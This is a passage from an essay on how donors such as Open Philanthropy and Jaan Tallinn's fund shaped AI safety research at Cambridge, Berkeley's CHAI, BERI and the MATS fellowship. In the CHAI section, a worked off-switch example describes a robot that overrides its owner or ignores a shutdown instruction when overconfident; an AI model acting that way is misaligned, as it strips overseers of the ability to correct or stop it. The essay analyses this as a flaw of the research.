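The Leverhulme Centre has studied a wider range of questions about AI than its neighbour, many of them in AI ethics. One group turned tests that psychologists use on animals, such as finding food behind a barrier, into a competition for AI systems called the Animal-AI Olympics. Cave and Kanta Dihal examined how stories and films shape what people expect of AI, and argued in "The Whiteness of AI" (2020) that Western culture usually portrays intelligent machines as white. Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth criticised companies' claims that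 AI removes race and gender bias from hiring.

The funders' interests may not fully explain the difference. A general research charity paid for broad work and a donor worried about extinction paid for work on extinction, but the centres' purposes already differed when they applied for funds. They also share staff, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later led a programme on the long-term effects of AI that involved both. In 2019 he and Cave argued that researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with future ones should cooperate, because many of their problems overlap. The Leverhulme grant clearly made room for subjects that a funder of existential-risk research would probably have passed over, but the comparison can't show that Tallinn's money kept anyone from studying them.

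### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre published "Democratising Risk", a critique of their own field. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated research on existential risk. By this they meant three ideas combined: that technology should radically enhance human beings, that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that the far future matters more than almost anything else. Someone who accepts these ideas may think that if humanity never settles space, that would be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Most people might disagree, and Cremer and Kemp thought that a small, unrepresentative group should not decide for everyone which risks are worth taking.

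Cremer made the argument about money most directly in an Effective Altruism Forum post that accompanied the paper. She wrote that a handful of wealthy donors and their advisers should not determine how a whole field develops. She called for breaking up the largest funding bodies, making their decisions more open, and giving people in the movement some control over where the money goes.

Cremer also said that some colleagues, often senior ones, had urged her and Kemp not to publish the paper. They feared that criticizing the movement's central figures would make it harder for the pair and their institutions to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, but that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

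Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's largest grant to the Oxford institute, replied on the forum that he was sad to hear of these fears and that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Cremer reported that some people who read drafts of the paper denied that a techno-utopian approach existed or dominated the field, and told her that the community already welcomed criticism.

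Nobody has shown that a funder punished either author, and Kemp kept his connection with the Cambridge centre. But Beckstead's promise answers only part of the complaint, because Cremer's colleagues had advised silence without any funder asking for it. If researchers drop a criticism because they guess a donor would dislike it, there will be no refused grant as evidence, and the donor may never know. The colleagues have not told their version in public, so the account is one-sided, but it is rare direct testimony about how dependence on a few funders can affect what academics are willing to publish.

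### How Tallinn decides what to fund

Tallinn's later giving runs largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave away about $2 million in its first round, in late 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. By 2026 it had helped him direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, Estonian World reports. Tallinn, also an early investor in Anthropic, provides most of the fund's money. Other donors have occasionally joined him, as the Future of Life Institute did in one round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

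The fund has no formal tie to effective altruism, but the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped evaluate its applications in 2026, called it "an EA-aligned group" in *Open Thread 428*. Its 2025 grants included $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Tallinn developed the fund's method, the "S-process" (S for simulation), with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. Applicants normally must first win a speculation grant, a quick payment that people chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers can approve. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The applications then go to a panel of "recommenders". The main panel has six members, and since 2025 two panels of three have looked especially for projects that use AI to protect freedom or to help people with little power.

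Recommenders draw a curve for each applicant rather than just proposing a sum. The curve shows the marginal value of money, which is how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has. It usually slopes downwards, because a group tends to spend its first money on its most important needs. If a recommender thinks a laboratory could use $200,000 well but would have no use for more, the curve reaches zero at $200,000. Recommenders discuss the applicants over several meetings and revise their curves as they go.

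Next, software allocates the money on the recommenders' behalf. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the software gives a small sum ($1,000 in the 2021 round) to the applicant whose next dollar is most valuable according to that recommender's curves, given how much each applicant has received so far.

In an invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to distribute, in steps of $100,000 for simplicity. A university laboratory, a policy charity and a training course have applied. Ana and Ben each score how much good the first, second and third $100,000 would do for each applicant, and neither sees any value in giving an applicant more than $300,000.

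| Applicant (invented) | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 8, 3, 1 |
| Policy charity | 5, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Training course | 1, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 4 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she scores highest. Ben also scores the laboratory's first $100,000 highest, but Ana has already paid it. He scores the laboratory's second $100,000 at only 3, so he gives $100,000 to the course, which he scores at 7. On her second turn, Ana gives the laboratory another $100,000, which she scores at 6, and Ben gives the course another, which he scores at 5. Ana then gives $100,000 to the charity, because she scores its first $100,000 at 5 and the laboratory's third at 2. Ben finishes by giving the course a third $100,000, which he scores at 4. The laboratory ends up with $200,000, the charity with $100,000 and the course with $300,000.

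If Ben had gone first, he would have paid the laboratory's first $100,000 himself, and each applicant would have ended up with $200,000. Small steps reduce this advantage because going first then affects $1,000 instead of $100,000.

The charity gets money even though Ben thinks it is worthless, and the fund intends this. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the process generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender, rather than those that excite all of them. Each recommender has something like the "golden ticket" that the White House science adviser recommended for peer review. In 2025 the fund partly balanced this by adding a simulated recommender, which used the average of the other recommenders' curves and directed about $3.6 million.

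### The donor's final say

Ana and Ben had equal budgets in the example. In the real process, Tallinn draws curves showing how much he values deferring to each recommender, and these help determine how much money each one directs. If he moved $100,000 from Ana's budget to Ben's, Ana would run out of money before she reached the charity, and Ben would spend the extra money on the laboratory. The charity would get nothing, even though neither recommender had changed a score.

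Tallinn also publishes his priorities before each round, and in 2025 he could make final adjustments to the amounts. The fund's page *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* says funders always have the final say over whether to implement the recommendations, and he can also support projects the process did not endorse.

The 2025 results suggest how much the amounts can change before a round ends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the freedom and fairness panels to direct between $2 million and $4 million each, but the freedom panel directed $14 million and the fairness panel directed $1.8 million. Tallinn may not be responsible for all of the difference, since recommenders who see good uses for more money can also end up directing more.

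Some recommenders have close ties to applicants. Two of the six members of the main panel in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended for $1.6 million in the same round. Of that, $46,000 came from the main panel and the rest from the freedom panel. Under the 2021 rules, recommenders could not direct money to an organisation with which they had a conflict of interest, though others on the panel could. Such rules stop recommenders from paying themselves, but they do not make the panel independent of the organisations it funds.

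In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post from July 2026, a recommender on that year's main panel complained of unreliable software, long applications that few people read in full, and a five-month wait between the deadline and the decisions. The curves were also easy to get wrong. One experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after the critic objected. The critic still thought the grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and liked the idea of giving several competing views a share of the money.

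A member of the team that runs the fund replied with corrections, saying that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form opinions on only 50. Zvi Mowshowitz, a four-time recommender who blogs as TheZvi, agreed with the specific criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), though he still viewed the fund positively overall. He consistently spent more than the expected 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. A recommender who is short of time will find it easier to judge groups they already know, which puts an unfamiliar university laboratory at a disadvantage.

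Habryka has since opened a version of the method to other donors. On his platform, Lightcone Commons, donors can follow evaluators' recommendations or choose grants themselves, and those who want to support the same project split the cost.

### What reached universities in 2025

The fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, about 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Only three of the published grants were payable to a university or its own trust fund:

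| University group | Recommended | Part from the fairness panel |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | $154,000 |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| Toronto NLP Group for AI Safety | $101,000 | $17,000 |
| Total | $582,000 | $341,000 |

Together they made up 1.7% of the round. Toronto could collect $51,000 of its share only if it raised the same amount from other donors. Cambridge received no grant, although Ó hÉigeartaigh was on the main panel.

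The direct payments leave out some academic work supported through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that helps university groups with hiring and administration. It was to receive $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab and $141,000 for its collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Adding both brings the total to about $1.44 million, or 4.2% of the round.

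How much money universities received depended a good deal on who recommended the grants. The fairness panel directed about 5% of all the money but almost 60% of what went directly to universities. It also recommended the whole grant for the Berkeley collaboration. The six members of the main panel directed $15 million, of which only $48,000 went directly to a university. The fairness panel included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and its interest in who benefits from AI is closer to established academic work in AI ethics.

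Universities may also have requested little funding. The results do not list rejected applications, and some researchers had to compete within their own university before they could apply. In *(CLOSED) Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, the University of Southern California announced an internal contest for the 2025 round because it understood that each institution could submit only one application. For 2026, the fund told universities that they could submit several if each came from a separate laboratory or project with its own plan.

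The Centre for the Governance of AI, which included former members of Bostrom's institute and had left Oxford in 2021, was recommended for $756,000, more than all three universities combined. To receive most of this money, it had to raise about $2.8 million from other donors.

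## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to build AI systems that pursue what people actually want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched it in August 2016 with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy. Russell was already one of the most prominent people in his field and had co-written its leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

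Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant, the topics the centre might study and a numerical forecast of how well the centre would do. Few other grants for alignment research allow such a close comparison between the donor's expectations and the results.

### The 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell's work with him several times. When it made AI a major priority for 2016, the two began planning a new centre. Nothing suggests that other universities competed for the money.

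Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety as part of mainstream AI research and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps build careers in it. Its staff were studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and their impression was that successful efforts very often included founding academic centres.

Open Philanthropy also wanted to support Russell himself. He seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI, "particularly the specific risks we are most focused on", than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of. It considered him a good communicator and later recommended $17,000 for a publicity firm to promote *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, according to the organization.

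Seven other academics joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, and the others were at Cornell and the University of Michigan. The proposal listed four areas that the centre might study:

- how a machine can learn people's values from several sources, such as text and video
- how to give a machine goals that contain vague terms, such as "health" or "death"
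- how human values are structured, given that people are inconsistent and can't think everything through
- conceptual questions, such as how to trade off the interests of different people

Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which held its first grant competition in 2015, and $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Leverhulme Trust was giving him $1.5 million over ten years, probably as Berkeley's part of the Cambridge-led centre described above. Open Philanthropy's grant made up 72% of the total from all four funders. That grant covered only five years, however, and counting only five years of the Leverhulme money raises Open Philanthropy's share to 80%.

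Both percentages describe Russell's known funding, not the centre's budget. Most of the other money was already committed or soon would be, and it supported his own research and students. The calculation also leaves out any grants held by the seven other academics. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which would have reduced Open Philanthropy's share over five years to about half. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result because competition was strong and the decision was many months away.

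Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder who might provide it soon. Without the grant, the centre very probably would not have existed in 2016. Judging whether the grant changed what Russell and his colleagues studied requires some explanation of their work.

### Learning what people want

In reinforcement learning, a programmer defines a numerical reward, and a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most of it. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, so a capable system may earn the reward in a way its designer would hate. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead watches how a person behaves and infers what reward the person is pursuing.

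Suppose a robot wants to know whether a woman in an office cares more about exercise or about saving time. It assumes that someone who cares about exercise takes the stairs 80% of the time, that someone who cares about speed takes them 20% of the time, and that the two are equally likely to begin with. If the robot sees her take the stairs once, the probability that she cares about exercise rises from 50% to 80%. If it sees her do so twice, the probability is about 94%:

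(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

The inference depends on the robot's assumptions. If the lift was broken and the robot didn't know, it would wrongly conclude that she prefers the stairs. She might also prefer the lift but take the stairs out of habit. Stuart Armstrong, of the Oxford institute, and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell a person's preferences from their mistakes, because many combinations of the two fit the same actions.

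There is also a problem with simply copying what a person wants. A robot that watches a man make coffee each morning should learn to make him coffee, and not to want coffee itself. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed a solution that they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot play the game together and both try to maximise the same total:

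sum over time of γ^t × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here R is the reward at each moment, which depends on the state of the world (s), the person's action (a_H), the robot's action (a_R) and the person's preferences (θ). γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The person knows θ, but the robot has only probabilities for what θ might be. The robot therefore gains by watching the person, asking questions and accepting corrections, and the person gains by teaching it.

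Later in 2016 the same four researchers applied the idea to a machine with an off switch. In an invented example, a robot estimates a 60% chance that an action would gain its owner 10 points and a 40% chance that it would lose the owner 10. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide.

| Robot's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Average |
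|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by letting its owner decide, because an owner who knows what they want will stop a bad action and allow a good one. A robot built this way therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone without being programmed to.

*Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, goes further. It credits the centre with a proof that assistance games lead to AI systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans". The example shows that this claim is too strong. If the owner makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, letting the owner decide is worth only 3 points on average. If the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting at once. In this example, the robot should defer only while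 the owner is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 95% sure it is right would override an owner who errs one time in ten, even if its confidence came from a flawed model of the owner. Ryan Carey made a similar objection in 2017, with examples in which a robot's mistaken assumptions lead it to ignore an instruction to shut down.

In "Should Robots be Obedient?" (2017), the centre's researchers Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell found that a robot that works out what people want can serve them better than one that follows every order, but that it can lose this advantage if its model of people is wrong. The result is useful because it shows that designers have to get that model right, but it does not guarantee that a real machine will defer.

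### The research before and after the grant

Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000, before effective altruism existed. This early work was not about preventing catastrophes, but by 2014 Russell was warning publicly about them in an article on superintelligent machines that he wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists.

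The paper that introduced assistance games also came before the grant. Founders Pledge lists it among the centre's most significant achievements, but it first appeared online in June 2016, two months before the centre opened. Russell credited an earlier donor, the Future of Life Institute, for some of the work leading up to the centre. He said that research funded by the institute was already producing "surprising new ideas for what safe AI systems might look like" (quoted in Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). Russell sat on the institute's scientific advisory board.

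Much of what the centre published afterwards fits the areas listed in 2016. "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) treats the reward a programmer writes down as a clue to what the programmer meant, so that a robot is cautious in situations the programmer never considered. In 2019 Rohin Shah and others showed that a robot can learn something about what people care about from the state of a room, before anyone moves. If a fragile vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably been taking care to avoid it. Shah and colleagues also tried to learn people's biases along with their values, and had some success in simple simulated worlds, but only by making extra assumptions, for example that people act almost optimally.

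Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Russell studied trade-offs between people by considering a machine that serves two people who disagree about how the world works. If both agree to the arrangement based on their own beliefs, the efficient policy gradually gives more weight to the person who makes better predictions. Vague goals such as "health" seem to have received less attention than the other areas.

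Other papers had little to do with the 2016 list. Micah Carroll and colleagues trained AI systems to work with people on a shared task, and found that a system that had learned how people behave did better than one trained only with copies of itself. Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for groups of closely connected neurons inside neural networks, which might help explain how the networks work. Both projects could interest readers who do not worry about human extinction. The grant evidently let students follow their own interests.

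The centre is therefore a much clearer case of selection, where a funder chooses researchers who already want to study what it favours, than of steering, where researchers change what they study to get funding. Open Philanthropy said it chose Russell for his existing concerns, and his publications support that. In a recent interview, ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, he was still arguing for machines that are never completely certain of their objective, and he complained that chatbots flatter their users because their training rewards them for pleasing people.

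The evidence is weaker for the students. A doctoral student who arrived at Berkeley in 2018 with a general interest in AI would have found a well-funded group working on human preferences, and might have chosen another subject if the group hadn't existed. Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would lead more people to work on AI safety in this way, but the centre's publications don't show how many students it influenced.

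### A forecast at even odds

Open Philanthropy had begun attaching numerical forecasts to its decisions early in 2016 so that it could later check how accurate its judgement was. It gave this $5.6 million grant a 50% chance of meeting a fairly modest target: in two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good.

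The forecast was probably wrong about spending. The centre spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and did not reach $2 million until 2019, a year later than forecast. These amounts may leave out what an outside charity spent on the centre's behalf. But even if the charity had spent its entire $403,890 grant from 2017 on the centre in 2018, that year's total would have been only about $1.85 million.

The centre very likely passed the test of reputation. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel, who compiled a bibliography of the field, found that its work had the second-highest number of citations in technical AI safety between 2016 and 2020. Major machine learning conferences also accepted several of its papers. Founders Pledge says the centre's academics have a "very strong reputation", but this is hardly independent support, because Founders Pledge based its recommendation on the expertise of Open Philanthropy's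 staff and its assessment of Russell closely follows Open Philanthropy's own. One of those staff, Daniel Dewey, had worked on AI safety at the Oxford institute and co-written a 2015 article on research priorities with Russell.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a result for this forecast. Its *Internal Forecasts* explains only the general practice. When Open Philanthropy reviewed its accuracy in 2022, it warned that the people who made predictions usually scored them too, and that the scored forecasts might not be representative. A single miss at 50% is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill, since half of such forecasts should fail.

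Russell estimated that, with full funding, the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Its annual spending never came near $7 million in its first five years. It fell to $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, partly because of the pandemic.

### The renewals

In November 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended another $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates a much larger renewal to January 2021. The renewal now stands at $11,955,246 over five years, or nearly $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual rate of the first grant and more than the centre had ever spent in a year.

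The grant investigator was Nick Beckstead, who had also investigated the largest award to the Oxford institute. Open Philanthropy explained the renewal in a few sentences, saying the money would let the centre expand its research and student training. It published no assessment of what the first grant had achieved.

Open Philanthropy also changed the size of the renewal in April 2024, without saying why. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put the funder's total support at just over $17.1 million in June 2022. Subtracting the two earlier grants leaves about $11.4 million for the original renewal, so the change probably added between $500,000 and $600,000. By June 2022 the centre had also received nearly $780,000 from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools money from many donors. Open Philanthropy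 provided 95% of the money from these three funders.

Open Philanthropy's known grants for the centre's work add up to about $20 million:

| Date | Paid to | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launching the centre |
| July 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $403,890 | Contractors and support staff |
| January 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
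| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Students and postdoctoral researchers |
| After November 2019 | Press Shop | $17,000 | Publicity for Russell's book |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal |
| Probably February 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster |
| After February 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $500,000 | Interns |

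The five-year grant from 2021 ended around January 2026, and the centre's funding since then is not publicly known. No third large grant has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that Coefficient Giving has stopped supporting the centre, because it now displays only featured grants instead of a full database.

The centre may still be spending the 2021 money. At the end of 2021 it had about $11 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend $1.75 million in 2022. At that rate the money would have lasted into 2028, though it would have run out sooner if the centre grew. Funders often let universities finish spending a grant after it officially ends. Professors can also bring in their own grants, which would keep students employed even if the centre's main donor stopped giving.

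### Where its researchers went

The number of people at the centre grew quickly, though its spending did not. Founders Pledge reports that the centre grew from a small group to nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated academics, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and five staff. It also took about seven interns a year. Its annual workshop had 85 participants in 2019, at an estimated cost of $1,000 each, and 150 when it moved online in 2020.

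Divided among those 30 or so researchers, the centre's entire 2020 budget of $1.65 million would have come to about $55,000 each, with nothing left for staff or events. That is not much for a doctoral student at Berkeley once tuition is included. Many of the students were probably paid in part by fellowships, teaching or their supervisors' other grants, so the centre's list of members overstates how many people depended on Open Philanthropy.

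By the early 2020s, former members had taken positions at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and the AI company DeepMind, according to Founders Pledge. Hadfield-Menell, who led the paper on assistance games, became a professor at MIT, where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. Shah started a widely read newsletter on alignment research while he was a student, then joined DeepMind. Adam Gleave, who also trained at the centre, co-founded FAR.AI, an intermediary that has distributed money from Open Philanthropy, which had helped to found the centre.

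Some of the centre's senior academics moved too. Griffiths left for Princeton in 2018, and in 2024 Dragan took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

These careers suggest that the centre achieved much of what Open Philanthropy wanted. Those who became professors at other universities train their own students, and the subject no longer depends on one group at Berkeley. But there is no comparison group, and Berkeley's AI department attracts some of the strongest students in the world, many of whom would have become professors or joined DeepMind anyway. If the centre had a distinctive effect, it was on what they worked on in those jobs. Moves into AI companies are also harder to count as a success for university research, though a funder that aims to reduce risk may not mind where the research happens.

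### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that provides university research groups with staff, equipment and services. Despite its name, it is not part of UC Berkeley. Its first major client was the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* explains the reason for using BERI: universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. The Oxford institute had the same problem. A donor pays BERI, a research group says what it needs, and BERI hires the person or buys the equipment, so the university never handles the money.

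BERI began by helping the centre with its website and events. It used the 2017 grant to take on more contractors and part-time staff and to pay some of its core staff. After professors and students said the centre could make more progress with engineering support, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for machine learning engineers. The largest grant, $1,126,160, was for a computing cluster for the centre and a part-time administrator to manage it, according to Open Philanthropy. Another $500,000 over two years was for stipends, software and computing power for the centre's interns, Good Ventures reports.

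These four grants total about $2.28 million, roughly one-eighth of the amount Open Philanthropy recommended directly to the university for the centre. They would not appear in a list of grants to UC Berkeley.

Other groups now use the same arrangement. Open Philanthropy recommended smaller sums to BERI for Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In October 2023 it added $70,000 to expand a programme offering university groups help that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*.

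The main benefit for a research group is speed. An internship may last only a few months, so if a university takes that long to approve a stipend, the approval comes too late. A computing cluster that arrives a year late may hold up several students' work. Engineers are also hard to hire on academic pay scales, and a charity can offer them short contracts at market rates.

Some of the rules that slow the university down serve a purpose, however. Large public universities usually require competitive bids for expensive equipment, advertise jobs, follow set pay scales and have complaint procedures. An intern whose stipend comes from a charity may not have the same protections as a university employee. California's public records law also allows journalists to request contracts and correspondence from Berkeley, but generally not from a private charity. BERI has its own board and must file annual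 accounts, but people outside the field have less say in what it does.

Berkeley also loses some overhead. If the $2.28 million had gone through the university at Coefficient Giving's current maximum overhead rate of 10%, Berkeley would have kept about $207,000 of it. The interns and engineers may still have used the university's desks, networks and supervisors. The centre benefits because more of the donation goes to its own work.

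The charity and its client also had close personal ties. Critch took leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to help launch both, and in March 2018 he became the centre's first research scientist, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. He also helped develop the method that Tallinn's fund uses to choose grants, and the fund has supported both organisations. Someone who knows both sides can see what a research group needs and arrange it quickly. But a university's purchasing office is useful partly because it has no stake in the research and can ask whether a group really needs a million-dollar cluster. With BERI, that question falls mainly to the donor and people who already believe in the work. There is no public evidence that BERI misspent the money.

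## From student groups to research posts: Stanford and the MATS programme

MATS is a research fellowship in which newcomers to AI alignment spend about three months on a project with an experienced mentor. It began in 2021 as a programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, under the name ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. It is now an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London, and in August 2026 it reported 631 alumni.

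A student may come to MATS through a campus group, a reading course or career advice, then go on to a doctorate, a non-profit or an AI company. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, took a similar route. He organised the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland until 2021, while working on a doctorate in physics, and joined MATS in 2022.

### Clubs, courses and career advice

Effective altruism groups at universities hold talks and discussions, and the Centre for Effective Altruism gives some of them money and advice. At this stage students are mostly choosing a cause, such as global poverty or AI, rather than a research question.

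The centre gave Crystal Lin's club at the University of Toronto "a bunch of grant money" and put her in touch with mentors she found "proselytize-y", she recalled in *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street. The club was only meant to introduce students to the movement's ideas, but she found this hard to do without also telling them which careers to choose. She resigned as co-president because she disliked how "instrumental" she felt. By 2024, the organisers of Penn's club had all graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety, so Hazem Hassan had to revive it. He said a club's leader can do more good by persuading others than by working on AI safety alone, though he also wants the club to be fun.

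Some programmes start with school pupils. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from more than 4,000 applicants, and offered them a summer camp in Berkeley and scholarships of up to $50,000. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund paid for it. Evan Osgood attended before his last year of school and found a class taught by alignment researchers convincing. He now studies the security of language models at Penn. Samuel Ratnam attended both Atlas and Non-Trivial, another programme funded by Open Philanthropy. He said that Non-Trivial's worksheets seemed to "indoctrinate you into an ideology", but he returned to help teach it and now does alignment research.

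Many students get their first list of research problems from a reading course. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy has supported, runs some of the best-known courses. In MATS's early years, Kidd wrote that the ideal applicant understood the field about as well as someone who had finished one such course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Whoever writes the syllabus therefore has some influence over which problems beginners think of as alignment. Mid-career people also take these courses. One research manager at MATS spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, then changed careers after taking courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp.

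80,000 Hours, a charity that William MacAskill co-founded in 2011, gives free career advice and takes its name from the number of hours in a typical career. Open Philanthropy has long been its largest donor. 80,000 Hours' advisers have for years ranked AI among the most important problems to work on, and in 2025 the charity made AI its main focus. An adviser may steer someone towards AI safety and suggest a fellowship, but usually has little say in what that person studies there.

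### From Stanford to an independent charity

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative opened in May 2020 as a collaboration between students and faculty. Stephen Luby, who studies infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science, already taught a course at Stanford called "Preventing Human Extinction". Open Philanthropy had recommended $250,000 for them to expand this work with student research and a speaker series. A larger grant in 2021 added student fellowships, career development and support for faculty. Founders Pledge also recommended the initiative to donors, and its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* cited Open Philanthropy's recommendation in support.

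The first MATS programme lasted two months. It carried the Stanford initiative's name, but Open Philanthropy's known grants for it went to outside organisations, starting with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI):

| Date | Paid to | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Stanford University | $250,000 | Student education | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | Stanford initiative | $1,500,000 | Student education over two years | Good Ventures |
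| May 2021 | BERI | $210,000 | Stanford summer fellowships | Good Ventures |
| November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | First MATS programme | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second MATS cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2022 | BERI | $400,000 | Stanford summer fellowships | Open Philanthropy |
| After April 2022 | AI Safety Support, a charity | $1,538,000 | Third MATS cohort | Open Philanthropy |
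| April 2023 | Conjecture, an AI company | $245,000 | Its work with MATS | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | MATS | Good Ventures |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | MATS | Open Philanthropy |

The grants for MATS in this table add up to about $11.4 million. Open Philanthropy also supported the programme in June 2023, but the amount is unclear.

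Until 2024 BERI was the programme's fiscal sponsor, so MATS operated under BERI's charitable status and BERI handled its money. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists donations since then. In 2024 MATS received about $6.2 million in cash, 65% of it directly from Open Philanthropy. Another $1.5 million of the total came from BERI, probably out of a grant that Open Philanthropy had just made to BERI for MATS. Including that money would raise Open Philanthropy's share to 89%, not counting the $2.4 million that went to AI Safety Support.

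MATS's income more than tripled in 2025, to $20.9 million, and 96% of it came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000. AI companies have given smaller amounts in kind, including Google credits worth about $100,000 and access to OpenAI's products worth about $120,000. Without Coefficient Giving, MATS would probably have to shrink drastically.

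Student programmes elsewhere had the same main donor. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* describes grants totalling $380,800 for undergraduates and graduate students to do summer research at Chicago. Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $509,543 for a student research programme in Cambridge, England, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program*. The grant came from a call for projects "aimed at growing the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future", so the donor evidently saw student research partly as outreach.

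### Getting in

MATS pays well by academic standards. For winter 2027 it offers $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply receive one. A full year at that rate comes to about $92,000, well above what most American doctoral students receive. In winter 2023–24, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni. Nearly half of that cohort were studying for a degree.

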